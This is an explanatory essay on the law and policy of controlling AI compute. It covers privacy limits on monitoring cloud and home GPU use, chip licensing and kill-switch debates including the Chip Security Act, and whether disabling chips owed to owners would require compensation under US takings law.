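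Before this ruling, Lu predicted that courts would protect the content customers store in the cloud, at least if they encrypt it, but not records of how much computing they use. *Chatrie* strengthens her prediction about content. She is probably still right about simple usage records, because the Court distinguished its bank and telephone cases without overruling them, and a cloud company must know how many hours of chip time to charge for.

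If very detailed usage records eventually showed what a customer was building, a court might treat them more like the location history in *Carpenter* than like a phone bill. Software trained on cloud companies' records of power and network use has already distinguished AI training from other work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Encryption and terms of service

Lu argues that cloud customers have a stronger claim to privacy when they take steps to protect their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt data so that only someone with the right key can read it. They also offer confidential computing, in which special hardware isolates the data during processing so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Lu compares these protections to locking a briefcase. Courts have long protected the contents of locked containers, and a few lower courts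 have applied the comparison to encrypted files and computers.

Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, took the opposite view in 2001. In Lu's summary, Kerr argues that encryption is like writing in code or translating a text into another language, neither of which courts have historically protected. For example, if police lawfully obtained a letter in an obscure language, they would not need another warrant to hire a translator. Kerr's critics reply that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because anyone can learn a language, whereas an encryption key is practically impossible to guess and at most two people share it.

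Kerr's point is strongest when the government already holds the encrypted data lawfully. Under a monitoring rule, the government would first have to get the data from the customer, and courts can protect it at that stage whether or not it is encrypted. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), for instance, an appeals court held that people could expect privacy in ordinary emails that their internet provider could open.

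Encryption may matter more in practice than in constitutional law. A cloud company that cannot read its customers' data cannot inspect it for the government unless it builds a way in. Lu argues that forcing the company to write that code would also be compelled speech. The courts have left a similar question open since 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues note that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could rule.

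A cloud company might instead argue that customers consented to searches when they accepted its terms of service. Courts disagree about this argument. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his files because Microsoft's terms allowed it to examine and disclose files to enforce its rules. In *Warshak*, the court held that the provider's contractual right to look at emails did not remove their owner's privacy. A New York court distinguished terms that mentioned law enforcement in passing from terms that clearly warned customers the company would help the police.

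Lu found that the big cloud companies' terms of service leave customers in control of their data and do not mention monitoring customers for the police. Companies could add such a warning, but that might not be enough to establish consent. Kerr, who doubts that encryption creates privacy rights, thinks terms of service should have no bearing on consent. *Chatrie* was not formally about consent, but the Court was plainly sceptical that people give up a constitutional right by tapping "yes" on a vague prompt.

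### Heat and electricity from a home

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home sends no data to a cloud company, so Lu's analysis does not apply to them. But a home computer still uses electricity and gives off heat, and courts have considered both.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents who suspected a man in Oregon of growing marijuana indoors pointed a thermal imager at his house. It showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, and the agents concluded that he was using powerful lamps. The imager could not show people or pick up conversations, but the Supreme Court held that the agents had searched the house. Its rule covers a device "not in general public use" that reveals details officials could otherwise have learned only by entering. The Court also rejected the argument that officials do not search a home if they only draw inferences from what they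 measure outside.

Graphics cards turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a thermal imager might detect a room full of them, much as one detected marijuana grow lamps in *Kyllo v. United States*. Under that ruling, agents would ordinarily need a warrant to use an imager to look for AI hardware in a home.

The Seventh Circuit applied this reasoning to electricity in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Illinois city, which owns its electric utility, fitted homes with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. A group of them sued, pointing out that appliances have recognisable patterns of electricity use, so the readings could show when people slept, ate or left the house.

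The judges agreed that the city was searching its residents' homes, because the readings could reveal at least as much as the heat measurements in *Kyllo*. The city argued that residents had volunteered the information by buying electricity, but the judges cited *Carpenter* and doubted that anyone accepts near-constant monitoring by choosing to have power at home.

The residents still lost, because the court found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the readings without any plan to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give the readings to police without a warrant or court order. The meters also brought large benefits, such as faster repairs after power cuts and cheaper electricity when demand was low. The judges weighed these benefits against the intrusion, much as European courts do when they ask whether a measure is proportionate. They warned that the result could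 change if the city took readings more often or let police see them more easily.

A program to look for forbidden AI models would lack most of the features that led the court to uphold Naperville's smart meters. Its purpose would be to find violations, and the operator would presumably share suspicious readings with investigators. It would also do nothing to improve the electricity supply.

*Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, Kerr's post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, criticises the ruling. Kerr argues that Naperville was recording how much electricity it delivered, and that courts have traditionally let each side of a transaction record its own part. He also notes that the court relied on the residents' claims about what the readings could show, without evidence from a trial. Franklin (2021) argues instead that the judges understated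 the intrusion, since a trained analyst could tell when someone showers or even which film they watched a year ago.

On Kerr's reading, *Kyllo*'s words about "general public use" also had the odd consequence that the government had to be careful with smart meters while they were rare but could do as it liked once they were widespread. The judges thought the meters were still too rare to be in general public use, although Pedroza (2023) cites federal data showing that nearly half of US electricity customers had one by 2017. The share is now well above half.

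A court would probably not excuse a reporting circuit in graphics cards just because every card had one. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court protected phone records partly because almost everyone carries a phone. *Kyllo*'s exception also makes more sense for something like an aeroplane, from which any passenger might look down into a garden, than for a meter, since ordinary people cannot read their neighbours' meters.

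*United States v. Karo* (1984) is another precedent against such a circuit. Agents hid a radio beeper in a can of chemicals before the suspects bought it. The Supreme Court held that planting the beeper with the seller's consent was not a search, but that monitoring it inside a private house was. By the same logic, the government might be able to have a monitor built into a card before sale but still need a warrant to receive its signals from someone's home.

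### What an electricity meter would show

The average US household paid $144 a month for electricity in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). At about 16.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that buys roughly 870 kilowatt-hours a month, or 29 a day. A graphics card drawing 500 watts around the clock uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which would raise an average household's consumption by about 40%.

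A monthly bill would show the increase but not the cause, which might be a cold month, a new baby or an electric car. Readings every 15 minutes would be more useful because the card would add a constant 0.125 kilowatt-hours to each one, which would stand out at night, when most appliances are off. An analyst could reasonably infer that the household had started running something that used a steady 500 watts or so.

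Many other uses of electricity look much the same. A 1,500-watt heater running a third of the time also averages 500 watts, though its use usually follows the weather. A demanding game may draw as much power from the same card for a few hours in the evening. Cryptocurrency mining is even harder to distinguish, because it can run the card steadily day and night, as a long AI job would. In a house with electric heaters, the card might not show up at all, because its heat would let the thermostat switch the heaters off for longer, leaving total consumption nearly unchanged.

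Most people who use a model at home do not run it all day. A good gaming card can generate 30 tokens a second, so in five minutes it could answer a dangerous question with 9,000 tokens, enough for a long set of instructions. This would use about 0.04 kilowatt-hours, a third of what a 1,500-watt kettle uses in the same time. Electricity monitoring is therefore most likely to pick out hobbyists and researchers who run long jobs, and to miss the person it was meant to catch.

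Police in Sacramento have looked for suspicious patterns in electricity use. For about a decade, the local utility searched its customers' records for signs of illegal cannabis growing and gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF, which represented residents in a lawsuit against the programme. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One of the utility's analysts admitted to having used 3,500 in a month, and analysts conceded that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use. Sheriff's deputies went to the home of a man who used extra electricity because of a spinal injury, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search.

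An average household with one 500-watt card running constantly would use about 1,230 kilowatt-hours a month, far below even the lower Sacramento threshold. The household would need six such cards to exceed that threshold. A threshold low enough to flag a single card would also flag many homes with no AI hardware.

### Whether police would need a warrant

Police might not need a warrant under federal law to get one suspect's monthly totals from a utility. In 2011 an appeals court allowed them to obtain traditional meter readings without one. But after *Naperville*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, a court would probably require a warrant if police wanted readings taken every 15 minutes for a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court has not ruled on smart meters.

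State law can give further protection. A California court ended the Sacramento programme because it broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data. EFF reports that police had asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers, and that the utility had analysed hourly readings. The court held that routinely searching whole postal areas, with no report of a crime, was not the kind of investigation the law allowed. But it rejected the residents' claim that the programme violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Residents of a state without such a privacy law might have lost a similar case.

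Police would also have difficulty getting a warrant, because they need good grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and running an AI model at home is not a crime. Even if a legislature banned certain models, police could not tell from an extra 12 kilowatt-hours a day whether someone was running one. They would need other evidence, such as a message about an attack or a record that the suspect had downloaded the model. With enough of it, they could already get a warrant to seize and examine the computer, so they would not need a monitoring circuit.

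Searching everyone's computers for a forbidden model would be harder to authorise. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* calls this a "reverse search", because it starts with a place, a search term or a pattern of behaviour and works back to the people who match. One federal appeals court has held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional for this reason, comparing them to the general warrants that let British officers search almost anyone in the American colonies. *Chatrie* did not decide whether such warrants are valid. Even if courts accept them for a known robbery at a known time, a permanent search of millions of home computers would have no particular crime to limit it.

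Google's response to geofence warrants also suggests that people might avoid such searches by keeping their data on their own devices. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer these warrants. Someone who switches from a cloud chatbot to a model at home similarly keeps their conversations on their own device. Police can still seize the device with a warrant, but they can't request the conversations from a company, because no company has a record of them.

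### Inspecting businesses and homes

Governments often inspect businesses without suspecting anyone of a crime. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law that allowed inspections of such yards for stolen cars. The Court reasoned that anyone who enters a closely regulated trade should expect less privacy on their business premises. It required that the government have a substantial interest, that the inspections be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and that the law substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting what inspectors may do.

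The Court limited this exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and police could arrest a hotel keeper on the spot for refusing. The Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral official first. It noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels need licences and must follow many rules, but the Court saw no clear and significant danger in running one.

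A licensing law for large AI data centres could be written to satisfy *Burger*. The government would argue that frontier AI is more like mining or gun dealing than running a hotel, and for industrial-scale compute it would have a reasonable case. If it lost that argument, it could still demand records under *Patel*, as long as the company could challenge the demand before facing a penalty.

Homes have much stronger protection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for him. But the Court made such warrants fairly easy to get, because inspectors could justify one with reasonable standards for a whole area, such as the age of its buildings, without suspecting a particular home. A government might therefore seek warrants to check homes with unusually large numbers of AI chips. However,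 the Court had in mind hazards such as faulty wiring and blocked fire exits, and an inspector who read someone's conversations with an AI model would learn far more about their life than one checking for those hazards.

A legislature might try to avoid the warrant requirement by making inspection a condition of a licence to own a powerful graphics card. The Supreme Court accepted a somewhat similar condition in 1971, when it let New York stop a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit. But owning a lawful machine is different from receiving public money, and buying a card for games does not make someone part of a regulated trade. Federal gun law makes a similar distinction by allowing routine inspections of licensed dealers without a warrant, but not of their customers' homes.

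## Remote disabling of chips and the security objection

Remote disabling would stop a computer from working, whereas inspectors and monitoring programs collect information while it runs. The main objection concerns computer security, because an attacker might be able to use the same mechanism as the regulator to stop a chip. The mechanism would also give the regulator power over everyone who depends on the chip.

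### How a chip would check its licence

Most designs rely on digital signatures. A licensing authority creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps one secret and uses it to sign licences, while the manufacturer builds the other into each chip. The chip can use this second key to confirm that a licence came from the authority, but nobody can use it to sign a new one.

A licence is a short signed message that names a chip and sets a limit. The limit can be an expiry date or, as in the design Ansari describes, a number of operations. If the chip reaches the limit before a valid replacement arrives, it stops or slows down. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 12 days of constant work.

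The authority therefore never has to send a shutdown command, because it can stop renewing a chip's licence. But the chips would also stop if the authority's servers failed or its budget ran out. A chip that ran until it received a signed stop order would keep running if the authority collapsed, but also if the order never reached it. Expiring licences suit a government that worries about smuggled chips, since smugglers are unlikely to leave a chip connected to receive a stop order.

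### How location verification differs

Location verification uses similar keys for a more limited purpose. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains one popular method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with signed proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can also cause delays.

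The server can determine roughly where the chip is but not what it is computing, and the chip keeps working wherever it is. If the result looks suspicious, people have to decide how to respond, for example by investigating the buyer or refusing to sell it more chips.

Location verification and licence checks both need a chip that can prove or check identities with a built-in key. A licence check also requires the chip to stop itself. Someone who accepts location verification can consistently reject that requirement, although adding a licence check would probably take less work on a chip that already supports location verification.

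### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips and some American policymakers had proposed built-in controls. Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches and should never have them.

Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defence so that one mistake does not bring it down, but someone who gained control of a kill switch could stop the chip however good the other layers were. Nvidia called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that its chips are used in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It also noted that when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments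 and companies hurried to remove them. Nvidia thinks it would be perverse to install a flaw on purpose, especially in hardware, where it is hard to fix later.

Some people compare a kill switch to the phone feature that lets an owner find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia replied that the owner chooses and controls that feature, and compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

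The security objection is strongest against a mechanism that millions of chips share, because one flaw would affect all of them. How it applies to a particular design is less clear. In a system of expiring licences, someone who stole the signing key could authorise chips that the government wanted to stop, but could not cancel licences that chips already held. A mass shutdown would require a long interruption of renewals or a flaw in the chip's own check. Nvidia did not distinguish these risks, and a rule limited to data centres would not affect many of the machines it listed.

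Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can track or switch off. Transformer attributes the company's resistance partly to fear of losing overseas market share. China is a potentially large market, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers there if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

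This interest is a reason to check what the company says about smuggling and feasibility, though it doesn't refute an engineering argument. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

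In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors a tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

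On 30 November 2026 Nvidia took a step towards tracking chips on its own initiative, announcing that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks the identity and location of data-centre chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. The Chinese news article *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026) cautions readers not to mistake it for a remote shutdown system.

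### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed to encrypt phone calls and which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The government wanted Americans to have strong encryption that police could still bypass with legal authority. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Officials could decode an encrypted call by using both halves with a block of data sent with the call, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not examine it properly.

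In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes chip tracking, says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's own paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, said that people could use the chip's encryption while keeping the government out, which is almost the opposite problem. The Center adds that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Political support collapsed, and the government abandoned the programme.

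Clipper is therefore weaker evidence than Nvidia suggests that criminals will exploit a government mechanism, because so few people used the chip that criminals had little reason to try. It does show that such a mechanism can fail to do what it was designed to do, and that customers may refuse to buy a product that contains one, which matters to a company that sells abroad.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the tracking bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It points out that Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, while location verification reveals only where a chip is, needs no new hardware and would operate openly. These are good arguments for location verification. A licensing system would be somewhat closer to Clipper, because a secret key would again give its holder power over other people's devices,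 although it would not decode anyone's messages.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip had been illegally diverted. It could be a timed signal of the kind Grunewald describes, but periodic inspections would also count. Commerce would choose among the options, and companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm.

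As introduced, the bill defined the covered chips by four export-control categories for advanced processors and the computers that contain them. Congress was targeting data-centre hardware, but these categories depend partly on speed and have also covered the fastest gaming cards. In October 2023 Nvidia told investors that new export rules covered its RTX 4090, which many people have at home. The bill requires a tracking mechanism on exported chips, so a card bought in an American shop would not need one. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an exploitable flaw could also affect American users, because companies sell the same chips in the United States.

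The two sides disagree most about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that opponents are describing powers the bill excludes. It quotes a 2025 version, under which nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The group says this clause forbids kill switches, but under the clause the Act only does not require them, and a manufacturer could still install one.

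The group also quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional", which does not describe a mechanism that the law requires for every exported chip.

Critics worry more about what would come after location tracking. The original bill ordered the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, and the Senate version also included the Defense Department. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points to a passage about "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which it takes to mean kill switches. It adds that policymakers already have designs to choose from. For example, a January 2024 report from the research organisation RAND proposed chips that perform only a certain amount of processing before they need a new licence.

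In the March 2026 version, Commerce would finish its assessment within two years of enactment. It would then have up to two more years to require any "enhanced" mechanisms it considered appropriate. The 2025 wording that the Secretary "shall" require them was changed to "may".

This bill would not itself impose a kill switch, as its supporters say, but its study could end with a recommendation for one, as critics point out. The final wording would determine whether Commerce could then order one without a new law. If the final text contains the kill-switch clause, manufacturers would argue that the clause limits the Secretary's later powers. The Secretary could reply that it describes only what the Act itself requires. Congress could settle this by stating that Commerce may not require any mechanism that stops or slows a chip.

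The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the chip bills gained momentum in November, after allegations about Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The proposal for location trackers was still pending on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that he saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

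If the March version became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to require location checks or inspections by December 2027. It could require enhanced mechanisms as late as the end of 2030.

### Machines that stay offline

Hospitals, banks and armed forces keep some computers disconnected from the internet to prevent leaks of confidential data. If a chip had to contact a licensing server to keep working, these organisations would have to connect the machines or stop using them. Trade associations made a similar complaint about the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the bill lets such sites rely instead on inspections, or on certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.

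A licensing system can work offline too, because the chip only has to receive a short file. An employee could download the file on another computer, check it for malicious software and carry it to the isolated machine. RAND proposed offline licensing of this kind. The site would still depend on someone delivering each new file on time for as long as it used the chips. If each licence covered a fixed number of operations, the authority could also estimate how much computing the site did from how often it requested new licences.

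Longer licences would reduce the burden and protect chips from a temporary failure at the authority, but they would make disabling chips much slower. Suppose every licence lasts a year and renewals are spread evenly. If the authority stopped renewing, only about a twelfth of the chips would stop in the first month, and half would still be running after six months. With weekly licences, every chip would stop within a week. Year-long licences might work against smuggling, where a delay of some months is tolerable, but they would do little in an emergency.

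### Who would sign the licences

A more basic objection is that whoever signs the licences gains power over everything that runs on the chips. A government could threaten to cut off a newspaper's cloud provider, a political opponent's company or an ally that displeased it. It might not have to carry out the threat, because a company that needs its licence renewed next week has a reason to stay on good terms with the authority. Foreign buyers would face this risk from a government they cannot vote out, and might choose Chinese chips instead.

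Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to limit this power in a January 2025 essay called *d/acc: one year later*. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm that AI causes. In case that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI.

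Under his proposal, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for all the hardware, so the three bodies could not stop one company while letting its rivals continue. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

Signatures that work everywhere would remove the power to punish a particular owner. They would also protect privacy, because the three bodies could publish them for anyone to download without knowing who owned which chip. An isolated data centre could bring them in by hand. But the bodies could not exempt a hospital or a power company from a pause, so they might hesitate to use the mechanism even when the danger was real.

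If three bodies share control and all must sign each renewal, a thief would need all three keys to forge one, but any one body could stop all the hardware by refusing to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that each body independently misses one week in a hundred. At least one signature would be missing in about 3% of weeks, causing roughly three accidental shutdowns every two years. If two signatures out of three were enough, an accidental shutdown would happen about once in 65 years, and no single body could force a pause. But a thief would then need only two keys, and two governments that wanted to keep computing could overrule a third that saw a danger.

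Clipper also split its keys, but between two agencies of the same government, so the split gave little protection against that government. Buterin's arrangement would need institutions that are independent of one another and trusted by all the main chip-making countries. Creating those institutions is probably harder than designing the signatures.

Restricting the mechanism to data-centre chips, as Buterin proposed, answers much of the objection made on behalf of individuals. The owner of a large data centre has engineers to install renewals and lawyers to challenge a refusal, and can keep spare licences for essential work. A person with a gaming card usually has none of these, and would lose their games, video editing and private AI model together if a renewal failed. Many people would try to remove the check from their cards, which would raise the problem Doctorow describes of protecting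 software in a computer from its owner.

Limiting a shutdown to industrial hardware would not fully protect individuals, because most rely on data centres for email, payments and medical records, and a shutdown could interrupt those services if they ran on the affected chips. An authority could reduce the harm by slowing chips instead of stopping them, or by exempting essential services. But exemptions would require licences that distinguish between owners, which would restore the power that Buterin's common signatures were meant to remove.

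## Whether disabling a chip violates its owner's property rights

An owner whose graphics card the government disabled could object on moral or legal grounds. The moral objection is that people have a right to decide what their own machines do and to inspect what runs on them. The legal objection is that the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If the government paid $2,000 for disabling a $2,000 card, the owner would have little left to sue for but would still have lost control of the machine. If it secretly installed a monitoring program instead, the card might keep its full value, so the owner could recover almost nothing despite having a serious moral objection.

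### The moral claim

Doctorow's objection to hidden software that enforces someone else's rules is based on this moral claim, and Montana's right-to-compute law also cites property rights. The claim is stronger for a computer than for most possessions, because a computer holds its owner's letters, photographs and work.

An owner can keep the right to inspect a device after losing the right to decide what it does. Drivers are not allowed to remove the emissions controls from their cars, but they can open the bonnet and look at them. Similarly, someone might accept a speed limit on a graphics card and still want to check that the limiter does nothing else.

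Ownership has always had limits on how a thing may be used. In a 1961 essay, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed the usual elements of ownership, including the rights to possess, use and manage a thing, and a ban on using it harmfully. On that account, owning a card doesn't give anyone the right to design a weapon with it. The millions of owners who would only play games, edit films or run a harmless model have a much stronger moral claim against having their cards disabled.

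### When the US government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The government can take property if it pays, so a successful claim would usually make a disabling programme more expensive without stopping it. Courts treat physical takings much more strictly than limits on how owners use their property.

*Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to let cable companies install equipment on their buildings. The boxes and wires took up very little room, but the Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small the loss or large the public benefit. The ruling was worth little to landlords, since the state's cable commission had set the normal payment at $1.

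The Supreme Court applied the same rule to movable property in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support raisin prices, a federal programme had made growers give up part of their crop without payment, including 47% in one season. The Court held that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". It accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without being a physical taking, but it treated the two differently because the Constitution also restricts the means a government uses.

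In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the rule to temporary access. California had let union organisers visit farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The majority held that this took the farmers' right to keep people out, and that the time limits affected only how much the state owed, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al*.

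Owners are much less likely to win in court when the government only limits what they may do with their property. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court weighed the economic loss, the owners' reasonable expectations when they invested, and the character of the government's action, and found no taking. A year later, in *Andrus v. Allard*, the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that traders had acquired before the ban. The traders could still keep, display or give away their feathers, so they had lost only one of their rights as owners.

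A regulation that makes land completely worthless normally counts as a taking, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). But the Court added that owners of movable goods should expect that a new rule might make those goods worthless, at least if they are useful only for sale.

Disabling a chip does not fit neatly into either group. Nobody enters the house or takes the chip away, so the government would call this a limit on use. The owner would reply that computing is the chip's only use, and that an outsider has ended it.

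### The bump-stock cases

The nearest precedent concerns bump stocks, which replace the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder. A bump stock slides back and forth with the recoil, so the shooter can fire almost as fast as with a machine gun. Federal law has largely banned machine guns since 1986, but between 2008 and 2017 the federal firearms bureau (ATF) wrote ten letters advising that various bump stock models were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people. ATF then changed its interpretation, and in December 2018 it gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in, without compensation.

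Several owners complied with the bump stock ban and then sued for compensation. In 2019 Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the US government, dismissed one of the cases. GunsAmerica's *Court Rules No Compensation for Companies Forced to Destroy 75,000 Bump Stocks* quotes Smith's reasoning that the government may take property that is "dangerous, diseased, or used in criminal activities" without paying. Lawyers call this authority to protect public health and safety the police power.

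The appeals court also refused compensation, but for a narrower reason. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the owners had accepted for the sake of argument that ATF had read the machine-gun ban correctly. The judges concluded that the ban had therefore limited the owners' property rights from the start, because it was older than any of the devices. The owners could not rely on ATF's letters either, because ATF had warned in its handbook that it might correct such advice. The judges declined to decide whether the police power alone would have excused the government from paying.

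In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and that ATF's rule was unlawful. The bump stocks had therefore been lawful property all along, and Smith reopened the case. The government argued that it had never seized anything. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2025) rejected this argument because owners who kept a bump stock faced prosecution. Like the raisin growers, they had received a formal legal demand, and the government did not have to collect the goods itself to seize them.

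In *Lane v. United States* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas reached the same result for a man who had owned three bump stocks. The judge added that the government could owe compensation even though ATF's rule was unlawful, because the agency had been doing its normal job when it issued the rule. An agency that exceeded its legal powers by disabling graphics cards might therefore still have to pay the cards' owners.

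The largest claim comes from Slide Fire, the company that made the devices. It says it destroyed more than 85,000 of them, worth $350 to $1,200 each, or between $30 million and $102 million in total. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, let the claim proceed in June. He also let the company seek the cost of destroying its stock and compensation for patents that the rule had made useless. These rulings only allow the claims to continue and award no money.

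Another appeals court had taken the opposite view of a state ban. Maryland made it a crime in 2018 to possess bump stocks and similar devices. Thacker (2020), in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan*, wrote for a 2–1 majority that this was not a taking, because owners did not have to give the devices to the state or anyone else. She relied on the passage about movable goods in *Lucas*, and said that few kinds of property were more heavily regulated. The dissenting judge answered that owners had to destroy, abandon or surrender their devices or send them out of the state, and so had lost every right in them. Maryland Shall Issue, the gun-rights group that lost, complained in *Court Uphold's MD's Taking of Rapid Fire Trigger Activators* that a state could now ban any personal property without paying, as long as it did not keep the property.

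The Maryland ruling would help a government that disabled chips, since the owners would keep the chips. But governments have regulated guns heavily for decades and have hardly regulated home graphics cards. Someone who bought a card for games had much less reason to expect a ban than someone who bought a device for firing a rifle faster. A data-centre company would find it harder to claim surprise, because its chips are already subject to export controls and legislators are debating further rules.

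The cases also suggest why a government might apply its rules only to new cards. Under the reasoning in *McCutchen*, people who bought a card after a clear law took effect would have no right to compensation for the limits it imposed. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let owners keep the ones they already had, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to Smith's 2026 ruling. A similar exemption for graphics cards would leave millions of capable cards in use for years. Without an exemption, a government that disabled 10 million cards with an average resale value of $800, for example, could owe $8 billion.

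### One graphics card in three versions

Suppose someone pays $2,000 for a graphics card and uses it for games, video editing and an AI model.

A graphics card's box might say that the card runs AI models at half speed, much as Nvidia disclosed its limit on cryptocurrency mining. The government has taken nothing if the manufacturer chose the limit, and even if the law required it, the buyer never owned a faster card. The buyer's strongest claim is therefore the moral right to inspect the limiter, because they agreed only to slower AI, not to anything else the software might do. If it also slowed down games, the buyer could sue the manufacturer for misdescribing the card.

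The buyer's consent means less if every card on the market has the same speed limit. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's suggestion that growers who disliked the raisin programme could sell their grapes for wine instead. But those growers had to hand over raisins, while a speed limit gives the government nothing to use or sell.

**Slowed by a later update.** The card runs at full speed for a year, and then a mandatory update halves its speed for AI. Its resale value falls from $1,500 to $1,100. The owner's strongest claim is that someone changed the bargain after the sale. If the manufacturer acted on its own, the owner could sue under consumer law. Sony faced such lawsuits after a 2010 update removed an advertised feature of the PlayStation 3, the ability to install other operating systems. It eventually settled. Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle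 claims that updates had slowed older iPhones, though it denied wrongdoing.

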